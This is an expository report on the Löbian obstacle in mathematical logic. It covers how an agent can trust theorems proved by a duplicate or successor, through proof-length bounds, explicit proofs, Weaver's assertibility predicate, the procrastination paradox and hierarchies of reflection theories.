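Even if the device shows only A, the agent may know how long the proof can be. If the duplicate writes a million symbols a second and has run for one day, its proof has at most 86.4 billion symbols. Let n be that number, and let □ₙA be the statement "A has a proof in T of at most n symbols". The agent can prove □ₙA from its knowledge of the device. This is more useful than □A because T proves □ₙA → A for each concrete n.

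There are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols, and a machine can check whether any one of them is a proof of A.

- If one of the strings is a proof of A, then T proves A, and so also □ₙA → A.
- If none of them is a proof of A, then T can verify this string by string, and so proves that □ₙA is false. The conditional □ₙA → A follows, because T refutes its condition.

This argument does not assume that T is sound, or even consistent, but it is hopeless to carry out. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and in the case that matters to the agent, the argument relies on a proof of A that the agent lacks. The agent needs a proof of □ₙA → A that it can write down without knowing whether A has a short proof.

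Partial truth definitions make this possible. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity, some formula defines truth for statements up to that level. A proof of at most n symbols contains only statements of limited complexity, so a single such formula covers all of them. T can then prove that the axioms in any such proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so the last line is true, and if that line is A, then A holds.

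Logicians have studied the length of these arguments when A is a contradiction. The conditional then says that T proves no contradiction in n symbols or fewer, a finite consistency statement written Con_T(n). *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) traces the question to Harvey Friedman, who asked in 1979 whether T has proofs of these statements whose length is polynomial in n. Friedman had shown that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on the theory. Pudlák showed that a polynomial number of symbols is enough for any theory with finitely many axioms that can encode finite sequences, and also for PA and the standard axioms of set theory. These proofs are far shorter than one would expect by analogy with Gödel's second theorem, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that the number of candidate proofs to rule out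 is exponential in n.

The bounds are closer together in proof systems where a proof can name an object once it has shown that such an object exists. In these systems, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has at least on the order of n/log² n symbols, and on the order of n symbols are enough if T has finitely many axioms. For the duplicate that ran for a day, n/log² n is about 65 million and n is about 86 billion. The bounds are these numbers multiplied by constants that the theorems don't specify. The number n itself takes only 37 binary digits to write.

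Pudlák states the bounds for contradictions, but a short argument, not in his paper, extends the upper bound to A. If we add the negation of A to T, any proof of A in T becomes a proof of a contradiction in the enlarged theory after a few more steps. By the partial truth argument, the enlarged theory proves that it has no proof of a contradiction that short, and hence that □ₙA is false. (The argument works even if the enlarged theory is inconsistent.) So T proves "if not A, then not □ₙA", which is equivalent to □ₙA → A.

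The resulting proof of A may well be longer than the duplicate's, which has at most n symbols, but the agent does not have to search for it. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), an algorithm can write out proofs of Con_T(n) in polynomial time. So an agent that knows the bound can write out a long proof mechanically instead of searching through exponentially many strings. It cannot do this with the unbounded conditional □A → A, because proving that conditional takes essentially the same work as proving A.

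A bound based on running time is usually much larger than necessary, since most of what a prover writes doesn't end up in the proof. A better device would display the length of its proof next to the theorem. If the agent has verified that the device reports lengths correctly, and the display shows 10,000, the agent can use n = 10,000 instead of 86.4 billion.

This remedy also requires the two reasoners to have the same theory. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of a theory S, then the lengths of proofs in S of Con_T(n) are not bounded by any polynomial. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who accepts only numbers of feasible size and reasons in a weaker system. Given such a result, any proof one could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the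 proof itself. If the conjecture is right, an agent can vouch for a fixed amount of its duplicate's work with a proof of moderate length, but not for the same amount of work by a reasoner whose theory proves the agent's own theory consistent.

### One argument for every length

An agent that uses length bounds has to write a new proof for each n, and would prefer one short argument for all of them. For a fixed statement A, that argument would have to prove "for every k, □ₖA → A". This is equivalent to □A → A, so Löb's theorem applies. Letting the statement change with the bound doesn't always avoid the problem. For example, p(k) could be the statement that the plan chosen by an agent with k symbols of memory is safe. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers such statements under the following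 hypotheses.

- S is a first-order proof system that can represent every computable function, can write a number k in on the order of log k symbols, and allows proofs to introduce and expand abbreviations.
- □ₖφ means that S has a proof of φ with at most k characters.
- E is a computable function that limits how much longer proofs become when S describes them. If S proves φ in k characters, then it proves □ₖφ in E(k) characters. For every φ and k, S also proves that □ₖφ implies □□ₖφ with an allowance of E(k) characters on the outer box.
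- p(k) is a formula with one free variable, and f is a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. That is, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c log k).

Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. Then, by the theorem, there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in provers designed for easy checking, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. Some such condition is needed because writing the number k in p(k) already takes about log k symbols. With a smaller allowance, no proof of p(k) would fit, and the conditional would be true only because there was no such proof.

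The proof follows the ten lines of Löb's argument, with a limit on proof length attached to each box. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The usual steps then yield a single proof, of some fixed length N, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Substituting a particular number for k gives a proof of ψ(k) in about 2N + log k characters. For large k this is less than g(k), so ψ(k) has a proof within the limit, and p(k) follows.

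The substitution step also explains why the theorem does not conflict with the separate proofs for each n. Friedman's lower bound shows that those proofs must get longer as n grows. If one general argument covered every n, each case would follow in about log n symbols, which is fewer than the bound allows. Pudlák observes that this gives a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem, because if T proved its consistency outright, it would have proofs of Con_T(n) that are too short.

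A designer might want one proof that, for every k, a device with an allowance of f(k) characters is right whenever it displays p(k). If S could prove this, it would also prove p(k) for all large k, whether or not the plans were safe. Bounding each device's resources therefore does not remove the obstacle when one proof has to cover devices of every size. Critch makes the general point in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, writing that infinite computing resources "are not to blame for the weirdness".

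Critch's main application of the theorem is to FairBot, a program that plays a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose source code it can read. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two copies meet, each appears to wait for the other, and Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The copies cooperate for all large enough k. S can prove from FairBot's code that if there is a short proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then it does, and the theorem then implies that it cooperates. The agent in front of the display cannot use the same argument, because FairBot makes the statement that it cooperates true by acting on a proof of it, while the truth of the lemma A does not depend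 on what anyone does.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, questioned whether the result applies to real programs, but the objection seems mistaken. The concern is that an agent reasoning in first-order logic cannot rule out that it is describing a non-standard structure, in which k̂ might be a non-standard element, larger than every ordinary number. No real program could then search far enough to find the proof. But Critch's theorem states that an ordinary number k̂ exists, found by comparing the growth of explicit functions, and that S has an actual proof about all k above it. Anything S proves holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, including the ordinary numbers. However, the theorem sets no upper limit on k̂, so it could still be too large for a program to search that far in practice.

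### Explicit proofs

Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs describes what the agent gains when it can read a proof. It replaces □A, which means "some proof of A exists", with t:A, which means "t is a proof of A", where t is a term for a particular proof. If s is a proof of A → B and t is a proof of A, then s·t is a proof of B. If t is a proof of A, then !t is a proof of t:A.

The principle t:A → A is valid in this logic. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) credits Kurt Gödel with suggesting in 1938 that PA proves it, and says that Artemov and Strassen proved this independently in 1992. The argument is the same as for bounded proofs. If the number t codes a proof of A, then PA proves A. If t does not code a proof of A, PA can establish that by calculation. Either way, PA proves the conditional.

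This is consistent with Löb's theorem because PA proves t:A → A separately for each particular t. The single statement "for every x, if x is a proof of A, then A" is equivalent to "if some proof of A exists, then A", which PA proves only when it proves A. A duplicate that displays only A has not supplied any t. The logic therefore explains precisely why reading the proof works, without giving the agent a way to avoid reading it.

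### Can PA verify its own consistency?

Artemov has used explicit proofs to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. If he is right in the relevant sense, the agent might be able to vouch for its duplicate in advance. The usual consistency formula, Con_PA, states that no x is a proof of 0 = 1, but in non-standard structures x also ranges over elements that correspond to no real proof. Artemov therefore considers the formula stronger than consistency, which concerns only finite derivations. In his view, the faithful version is the infinite series of statements "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

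Artemov proves a series of this kind with what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a program that computes, for each n, a proof in PA of the nth statement. The verifier is a single ordinary proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. To prove consistency, the selector takes a derivation, works out how complex its formulas are, and chooses a partial truth definition that covers them. It then builds a proof that every line of the derivation is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. PA can verify that this procedure works for every derivation. Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI has disappeared.

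The claim drew replies on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list when he first put it forward in 2019. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, wrote that logicians had long known how to replace the consistency formula with a weaker series of statements. For each finite set of its own axioms, for example, set theory proves that the set has a model. Chow saw no new philosophical insight in the proposal.

Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more technical objection about the statement "for every n, PA proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1". Heck pointed out that a weak fragment of PA can prove the corresponding statement about any theory with basic arithmetic, including one that has 0 = 1 as an axiom. The reasoning is the same as in Weaver's argument about quantified belief, and it works even if the theory is inconsistent, so the guarantee is worth little. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), Artemov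 replied that he accepted the analysis but that it concerned a notion he had rejected.

Artemov's 2026 paper addresses a similar difficulty with selectors. Suppose a selector first checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the selector derives the required statement from the contradiction, and otherwise it confirms the statement by calculation. PA verifies this selector too, although the selector provides no real evidence of consistency. Artemov excludes it by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal one, and he argues that the traditional view needs a similar judgement to exclude Rosser's definition of provability. This is a fair answer to a logician, but it is less useful to an agent that acts only on formal proofs, because such an agent has no informal judgement to apply.

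Artemov also stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, which makes them safe but limits what they can do for the agent. Given any particular derivation, the agent can prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and it can prove in advance that it will always be able to do so. But it cannot prove that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, because that would require assuming that what T proves is true. It therefore cannot make a prediction about everything the duplicate will ever display.

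Kurahashi and Sinclaire each noticed a limit to the method in 2019. PA has no selector proof of consistency for any theory that contains PA and the axiom Con_PA, so an agent that reasons in PA can't use the method on a colleague that has adopted PA's consistency as an axiom. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but also shows that PA has such proofs for infinitely many sound theories stronger than itself.

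### More time, other sensors and judgement in advance

If the duplicate has run for a thousand years, the agent can't repeat its search. But the duplicate may have found a short proof, which the agent can read. If the agent knows the proof's length, it can instead write its own. If even the shortest proof is too long for the agent to read or write, none of the remedies helps, and the agent knows that A is provable but can never use A.

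A different problem arises if the duplicate used a sensor reading, O, as a premise, because physically identical machines in different places receive different readings. In that case T may not prove A, and the agent could search forever without finding a proof. Reading the duplicate's proof gives the agent only O → A. To decide whether to believe O, the agent has to judge the reliability of the duplicate's camera or thermometer, as it would for any other instrument.

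Trust is hardest to establish when the agent must judge the duplicate before the duplicate runs, as a parent judges a successor. There is no proof to read yet, and running the successor's search beforehand would mean doing its work for it, so only the length bound helps. If the successor will write at most n symbols before it shuts down, T can use a partial truth definition to prove, in one theorem, that everything the successor proves in that time is true. This theorem implies Con_T(n), so its proof must have at least n^ε symbols, and the best general construction that Pudlák describes needs on the order of n even under favourable conditions. The parent may therefore have to write about as much as the successor will. If the successor has no fixed lifetime, the parent needs a single argument that covers every n, and a consistent T does not contain one.

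## Letting the agent act on what is provably provable

An agent that sees its duplicate display A can prove □Safe(X) but is not allowed to act on it. A designer can lift this restriction by loosening the rule for action, without changing the theory T. Under the looser rule, the agent may do X once T proves □ᵏSafe(X) for some particular k ≥ 0, where □ᵏ stands for k boxes in a row. A proof of Safe(X), □Safe(X) or □□Safe(X) is therefore enough.

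Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered and rejected a version of this rule for successors, as attempt (c) in section 3 of their 2013 paper. Nik Weaver suggested the rule for the display case at MIRI's workshop in December 2013, though he did not think it was enough. On the day the workshop opened, Benja Fallenstein explained the suggestion in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* and pointed out a gap in it. (*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post from July 2015, names Fallenstein as the author.)

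The looser rule resembles another rule, under which an action qualifies if it is safe or if T proves that it qualifies. That other rule permits every action, because it refers to itself and Löb's theorem therefore applies. The looser rule avoids this self-reference because every statement on the new list ends in Safe(X), however many boxes come first.

### What the looser rule permits

Suppose T is sound. If T proves □Safe(X), then □Safe(X) is true, so T also proves Safe(X). The same reasoning applies to any number of boxes. The looser rule therefore permits exactly the actions that the strict rule would permit an agent with unlimited time, and only lets the agent reach them sooner. The agent still refuses to write 3 and 5 in the registers unless T proves that this is safe.

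The looser rule does depend more heavily on soundness. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves no false sums, but it proves □⊥ and therefore □Safe(b) for every action b. An agent that used it under the looser rule could do anything. (This comparison is an addition to Fallenstein's discussion.)

In the display case, the agent already has □Safe(X), so it may do X. If the duplicate has proved only □A and displays this clearly, the agent proves □□A. It can also put two boxes in front of the conditional A → Safe(X), and distributing them gives □□Safe(X), which is enough for it to do X. The agent passes the test for action but not for belief, because the display still doesn't let it assert A.

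The rule also helps an agent that reads its own theorem back from outside storage, like the restarted program on the laptop. *Vingean Reflection* uses a notebook as the storage. Each trip through the notebook adds a box to the theorem, but the box doesn't change what the agent may do. If two lemmas have different numbers of boxes, and each has at least one, the agent can use internal necessitation to add boxes to the lemma with fewer and then combine the two.

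*Vingean Reflection* calls this kind of agent a "box-ignoring system", but it ignores only the boxes in front of a whole sentence. Weaver shows why it must not ignore boxes inside a sentence. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

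### The missing count

An exact duplicate of this agent also follows the looser rule, so it treats A as established when it has proved □ᵏA for some k. Suppose the duplicate displays A on that basis without showing k. The agent can then prove that for some k, T proves □ᵏA, and hence that "for some k, □ᵏSafe(X)". But its rule requires a proof of □ᵏSafe(X) for one particular k, and the agent can't tell from the display which k that is. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both responded to Weaver's suggestion by objecting that the agent still does not trust a system that reasons just as it does. If the display showed k next to A, the agent could add one to k and act.

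It may seem that the agent could settle on some large number of boxes and use that. Suppose T could always pass from "for some k, □ᵏA" to □ⁿA, for a number n that the designer has fixed in advance. If □ⁿ⁺¹A holds, then "for some k, □ᵏA" holds too, so T would prove □ⁿ⁺¹A → □ⁿA. This conditional has the form "if B is provable, then B", where B is □ⁿA. By Löb's theorem, T would prove □ⁿA for every A, including 0 = 1, and so T would not be sound. (The post states the failure without this derivation.)

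A designer could instead let the agent act on the statement "for some k, □ᵏSafe(X)", which is how the 2013 attempt states the condition. Call this statement E. The agent can now use the display of a machine that follows Weaver's list. But the agent's duplicate also has the new permission, so it may display its result after proving E, and then the agent learns only □E. This puts "for some k" inside a provability statement, and the agent needs it outside. Löb's theorem blocks this step too, because T proves □E → E only if it proves E. The reason is that T can prove that some number has a property without proving it of any particular number. The designer could add □E to the list, and then further statements with infinite counts, but the same difficulty returns with a duplicate that uses the whole of the longer list.

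However, the agent needs only an upper bound on the number of boxes, not the exact count. By internal necessitation, T proves □ᵏA → □ᵏ⁺¹A whenever k is at least 1. So if the agent knows that the duplicate used at most 1,000 boxes, it can prove A with 1,001 boxes in front and act on that. Fallenstein's post does not include this remedy. A duplicate that writes its boxes one at a time cannot write more than its running time allows, so the agent can often work out a bound from how long the device has been on. Not knowing the exact count stops the agent only when it can put no limit on the duplicate's work, for example when it has to approve all of the duplicate's displays before the duplicate starts.

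*Vingean Reflection* raises the same difficulty about actions. Suppose an agent facing a hard decision sees its copy choose an action in a situation that is the same in every relevant respect. The agent could save a lot of computing by choosing that action too. According to the post, a box-ignoring agent cannot do this, because it knows that its copy had a proof of safety behind some number of boxes but cannot tell the number by watching. The post leaves open whether "some clever fix" exists, and a bound on the copy's running time looks like one.

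### The thesis advisors

Fallenstein then argued that the agent's reluctance is, in a sense, correct. In the parable that gives the post its subtitle, a young mathematician tells a friend about a surprising theorem. When the friend asks for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who reasons in exactly the same system as she does and states only what she has checked. The advisor had heard it from her own advisor, and so on without end, because the story takes place in a world with an infinite past. Nobody in the chain has ever derived the theorem from the axioms, but this doesn't trouble the mathematician. She thinks infinitely many people have proved it, each in a slightly different way, since each proof cites a different advisor.

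Fallenstein had no formal proof that a sound system excludes such a chain, but was fairly sure that a proof exists. Löb's theorem gives a simple version. Suppose the people are numbered backwards from the mathematician, and let φ(x) be the statement person x passes on. Suppose also that T proves, for every x, that if φ(x + 1) is provable then φ(x) holds. If T proved that every φ(x) holds, then each φ(x + 1) would be provable, so each φ(x) would hold. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if it is provable that every φ(x) holds, then every φ(x) holds". By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ(x). Since φ(x) could be 0 = 1 for every x, a consistent T cannot accept this kind of testimony for all statements.

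Displaying a count with each theorem prevents the problem. If a prover accepts A because another prover displays A with the number 1584, it may display A only with a number of at least 1585. The numbers fall by at least one with each step back, so following the chain back from 1585 leads within 1585 steps to a prover that proved A outright. The chain must have a beginning because natural numbers cannot decrease forever. Displaying an upper bound on the count has the same effect. Fallenstein thinks any satisfactory solution needs some quantity that decreases along the chain, and liked Weaver's idea because the provers' theories do not have to get weaker as that quantity decreases.

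The parable is a good reason not to accept a theorem merely because a reasoner of the same kind accepts it, but a weaker reason to refuse whenever the agent lacks a count of the advisors. Knowing that the chain is finite, whatever its length, gives all the assurance the parable calls for. Yet the agent can prove that the chain has some length k and still not be allowed to act. Non-standard structures explain the difference, although the post does not mention them. If k is one of their extra elements, subtracting 1 repeatedly never reaches 0, so a chain of k advisors can look the same from the near end as the chain in the parable. T cannot exclude these structures, so the agent's caution is appropriate given what T can prove, but excessive for an observer who knows that k is an ordinary number.

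### Do endless chains matter in a finite world?

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that only an infinitely large world could contain such a chain, and that infinite worlds cause many other problems, such as utilities whose sum does not converge. The post quotes some of Yudkowsky's jokes on the subject, including one in which people own a Porsche for every natural number but have to trade Porsche number t for a BMW at each time t. Each trade is only a small loss, but every Porsche is eventually traded away.

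According to the post's reply, the real world is probably finite, but standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds precisely, and PA and set theory can formalise that mathematics. If a proposed theory failed in an infinite world, one could turn the story of the advisors into a formal proof of a contradiction. For example, PA* is a theory that assumes its own soundness. When the advisors all reason in PA*, the story becomes a proof that PA* is inconsistent, and this inconsistency would affect an agent that used PA* in a finite world too.

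This answers the objection when it is about a choice of axioms. It is less convincing for a rule of action, which adds nothing to T and so cannot make T inconsistent. A rule that leads to a bad action only in a world without a beginning might do no harm in a world that has one. The requirement of a count therefore needs a different defence, and a comment under *Vingean Reflection* gives one that involves a single agent and no infinite past.

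The commenter imagines Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, telling the agent that it will soon take action a. The agent knows that it takes only actions it has shown to be safe, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. The prediction comes true, and the same reasoning would work for any action. Requiring a count breaks this loop, because a decision needs a higher number than the earlier judgement it relies on, and in a loop a number would have to be higher than itself. In response, the post's author stipulated that the agent must know that its copy decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of copies ends. If the agent also knows that the copy proved the action safe outright, Weaver's simple rule is enough.

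### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's paper addresses further cases that the list of boxes cannot handle. In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver told Muehlhauser (2014) that his "paradoxes" are highly counterintuitive but not outright contradictions. In one of them, which he credits to a suggestion by Cameron Freer, T proves "A or □A". A holds either way, because if □A is true, then A is provable and, given soundness, true. But T may prove neither A nor □A separately, and then the agent may not act.

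For an example not taken from Weaver, let A be the statement that T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so T can prove "T is consistent, or T proves that T is consistent". But a sound T never proves A, or A with any number of boxes in front. In the display case the agent could find the missing proof by searching long enough, but here no proof exists.

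Weaver solves this by adding a predicate for assertibility to the theory. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, that justification is a proof in the everyday sense, a conclusive argument that need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. Weaver writes the predicate as a box, but this report uses the letter W to avoid confusion with provability, so W(A) means "A is assertible". The main axioms are as follows.

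- If A, then W(A). Weaver calls this principle "capture".
- If W(A → B) and W(A), then W(B).
- W(A and B) holds exactly when W(A) and W(B) both hold, and W(A or B) exactly when at least one of them does.
- W("for every n, A(n)") holds exactly when W(A(n)) holds for every n.
- If W(A(n)) holds for some n, then W("for some n, A(n)") holds.

Provability does not satisfy capture. Weaver defends capture for assertibility on the grounds that anyone who has a proof in the everyday sense can recognise it as one. He leaves out the converse, "if W(A), then A", which he calls "release". Assuming release would mean assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use release.

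A version of the liar paradox shows why omitting release matters. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, capture gives W(L), which contradicts L, so L is false. With release, W(L) would imply L, so W(L) would also be false. But "not W(L)" is equivalent to L, so the system would contradict itself. Without release, the argument shows only that L is false. Weaver also does not assume the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is true or false, for statements that contain W. With that law, the system would prove W(0 = 1).

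One more axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. Capture yields this for each axiom separately, but the next step needs it as a single statement. The enlarged system S can then reason about an arbitrary proof in S. The axioms in the proof are assertible, and each rule leads from assertible lines to another assertible line, so the last line is assertible. Hence S proves that whatever S proves is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because S cannot pass from W(A) to A. S also proves that its own consistency is assertible, although it cannot prove that it is consistent.

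Weaver then changes the rule for action so that W(A) permits any action that A permits. In the display case, the agent infers W(Safe(X)) from "Safe(X) is provable in S" and does X. It can also act on "A or □A", because A and □A each imply W(A). If it has proved that every A(n) is provable, it can infer that every A(n) is assertible, and then that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible too. The list of boxes only let the agent act sooner in ways it could have justified anyway. Weaver's rule also lets it act on the consistency of S, which no search would ever prove.

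Weaver also proves a limit on the harm this can do. If the original theory, before he adds W, is sound, then S proves no false statement of arithmetic, and it does not prove W(A), W(W(A)) or any further iteration of W for a false arithmetical A. Consistency alone would not be enough, because if the original theory is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", S proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The theorem covers only arithmetic. Weaver expects a counterpart for set theory and assumes one for theories that describe agents and goals.

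The missing count is also a problem in this system, although Weaver's paper does not apply the system to this problem. His rule for action applies to its own results, so if W(A) permits an action, W(W(A)) does too. A duplicate could display A after proving it with any number of Ws in front, and the agent would again know only that some such number exists. Weaver's method for proving the limit also shows that, if the original theory is sound, S cannot in general reduce an unknown number of Ws to a fixed one. A bound on the number would help, as before, because capture lets the agent add as many Ws as it likes.

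Weaver's system helps less when an agent wants to hand over the power to act. He lets each agent act once it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible a certain number of times over, as in W(W(W(goal))), and gives each successor a number one lower than its parent's. With ordinary numbers the line of successors would run out, just as the advisors' count does. Weaver therefore uses a series of constants c₁, c₂, c₃, …, with an axiom for each that it is one greater than the next. This makes c₁ greater than every ordinary number, so the line never runs out. Weaver suggests thinking of c₁ as some very large unspecified number, but he admits that the system is "nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution. Because the countdown need not end, nothing in these conditions seems to stop every agent from doing nothing but activate the next one, in which case nobody ever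 achieves the goal.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares call a failure of this kind the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will press it later still. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it need not do so now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

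The thesis advisor example needs an endless past and the button example needs an endless future, but in both, each reasoner trusts the next in line and nobody does the task. Fallenstein and Soares give the argument informally and say it is not hard to formalise. One way is to let φ(x) mean "someone presses the button at step x or later" and suppose that the agent at step x presses it unless T proves φ(x + 1).

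1. If the agent at step x does not press the button, then □φ(x + 1). This follows from its program.
2. If □φ(x + 1), then φ(x + 1). This is the assumption that the later agents' reasoning is sound.
3. So φ(x) holds for every x, because either the agent at step x presses the button or someone does so later.
4. T has now proved φ(x + 1) for every x, and by necessitation it can prove that it has.
5. So no agent presses the button, again by the program.

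Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so a theory that contains the assumption in line 2 is inconsistent. If T is ordinary set theory, Löb's theorem rules out line 2. The agent then cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that set theory avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, and that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

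Weaver's simple rule meets this condition. Under it, the agent would wait only if T proved, behind some particular number of boxes, that someone will press the button later. If T is sound, that statement is still true with all its boxes removed, so someone does press the button. (This report adds this check to the published comparison.) However, *Vingean Reflection* notes that the rule does not solve the original Löbian obstacle, so an agent that follows it still cannot approve a successor in general terms.

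Giving each agent a different theory does not by itself avoid the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* locates the flaw in an endless sequence of logical systems, each of which proves the next one sound. A workshop note by Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such sequences. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. None of them is true of the ordinary numbers, so each has at least one false theorem.

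The kind of goal matters too. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, showed that the theories in an endless sequence can all be sound if each proves only the consistency of the next. That weaker guarantee is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", if a computation can settle whether the world still exists at any given time. An agent that breaks this goal does so at a definite time, so a computation can expose the failure. When agents keep putting off pressing the button, no definite time marks the failure, because someone might still press it later.

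## Giving each trusted reasoner a weaker theory

Weaver's rule lets an agent act on its duplicate's theorem without asserting it. To pass the test at the level of belief, the agent must be able to prove that whatever the other reasoner proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out when both use the same theory, but not when the agent's theory is stronger.

### The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2

Let T be a sound theory. T+1 adds the soundness schema for T to the axioms of T, T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. PA*, which assumes its own soundness, is inconsistent, but these theories avoid that problem because each new schema is about a theory that was already defined. Since T is sound, the conditionals that T+1 adds are true, so T+1 is sound too, and the same reasoning applies to every later level.

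Suppose the agent reasons in T+1 and the device with the display reasons in T. The agent establishes that T proves A, applies the schema and asserts A. It then derives Safe(X) and does X. It passes at both levels, and since T+1 is sound, it still refuses to write 3 and 5 in the registers.

An exact duplicate of this agent also reasons in T+1, so its proof of A may have used the schema for T. The agent then learns only that T+1 proves A, and it has no axiom that lets it infer A from that. The same problem arises if both machines reason in T+2. An agent at any level can accept theorems from machines below it, but not from a machine at its own level.

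Successors follow the same pattern. An agent at T+3 can approve a successor at T+2, which can approve one at T+1, which can approve one at T. The hierarchy has no theory below T for the last agent to give a successor.

### Levels beyond the finite ones

A designer can start higher, for example with T+ω, which contains the axioms of T+n for every natural number n and proves each T+n sound. Above it are T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and so on, indexed by the ordinals, which continue counting past the natural numbers. According to *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences long before anyone applied them to agents, and showed that, in a rather technical sense, they prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

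Ordinals have no infinite descending sequence, so every chain of successors still ends. An agent at T+ω has to choose a finite level for its successor, and if it chooses T+1,000,000, at most a million more successors can follow. An agent that starts at ω·2, the second limit after 0, can postpone that choice. Its successor might use level ω+50, and a later agent at level ω would pick the finite level, so nobody can say beforehand how long the chain will be.

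This hardly restricts a designer who only wants many successors, since T+10¹⁰⁰ allows more of them than anyone could build. But it still doesn't let an agent trust its duplicate, because the two are always at the same level, however high that is.

T+ω offers a partial remedy that the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff does not discuss. Any proof in T+ω is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, all of which belong to T+n for some n. If the duplicate displays n next to A, the agent can prove that T+n proves A. T+ω contains the axiom "if T+n proves A, then A", so the agent can assert A. An upper bound on n is also enough, because each level includes the levels below it.

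The displayed level works like the number of boxes in Weaver's rule, except that here the agent asserts A and doesn't merely act on it. The agent's own proof of A uses an axiom of T+(n+1), so it must display A with the number n+1. Because the number rises each time, two machines cannot justify a theorem just by citing each other. Without the number, the agent would know only that some T+n proves A, which is the same as knowing that T+ω proves A, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

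At least one theorem prover already used levels in this way. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an extension of the Nuprl system that adds a rule for inferring A from "A is provable". Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

### What the lower theory cannot prove

Each step down the hierarchy loses theorems. For example, T+1 proves that T is consistent, but T does not. Goodstein sequences show that the loss also affects statements about ordinary calculations.

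To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. This sequence keeps growing for a very long time, but it eventually reaches 0, after more than 10¹²¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps.

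Reuben Goodstein used infinite ordinals to prove in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove this. For each starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0, and PA can even prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. But it can't infer from this that every sequence reaches 0.

PA+1 can take this step if its soundness schema also covers statements with a variable: "for every n, if PA proves A(n), then A(n)". Logicians call this version uniform reflection, and the rest of this section uses it. A schema that covered only fixed statements would not be enough.

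Suppose an agent wants every request to be answered eventually, and is considering installing a server that answers request number n only after running through the Goodstein sequence that starts at n. An agent that uses PA+1 can approve the server, but its successor, which uses only PA, cannot. If the successor saw the older machine display the theorem that every request gets an answer, it would learn only that PA+1 proves it. An agent can therefore accept another machine's theorems only if that machine can prove less than it can. Such a machine may still be very useful, since a fast prover in PA can settle many questions that a slow prover in PA+1 would never reach.

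### Theories that descend forever

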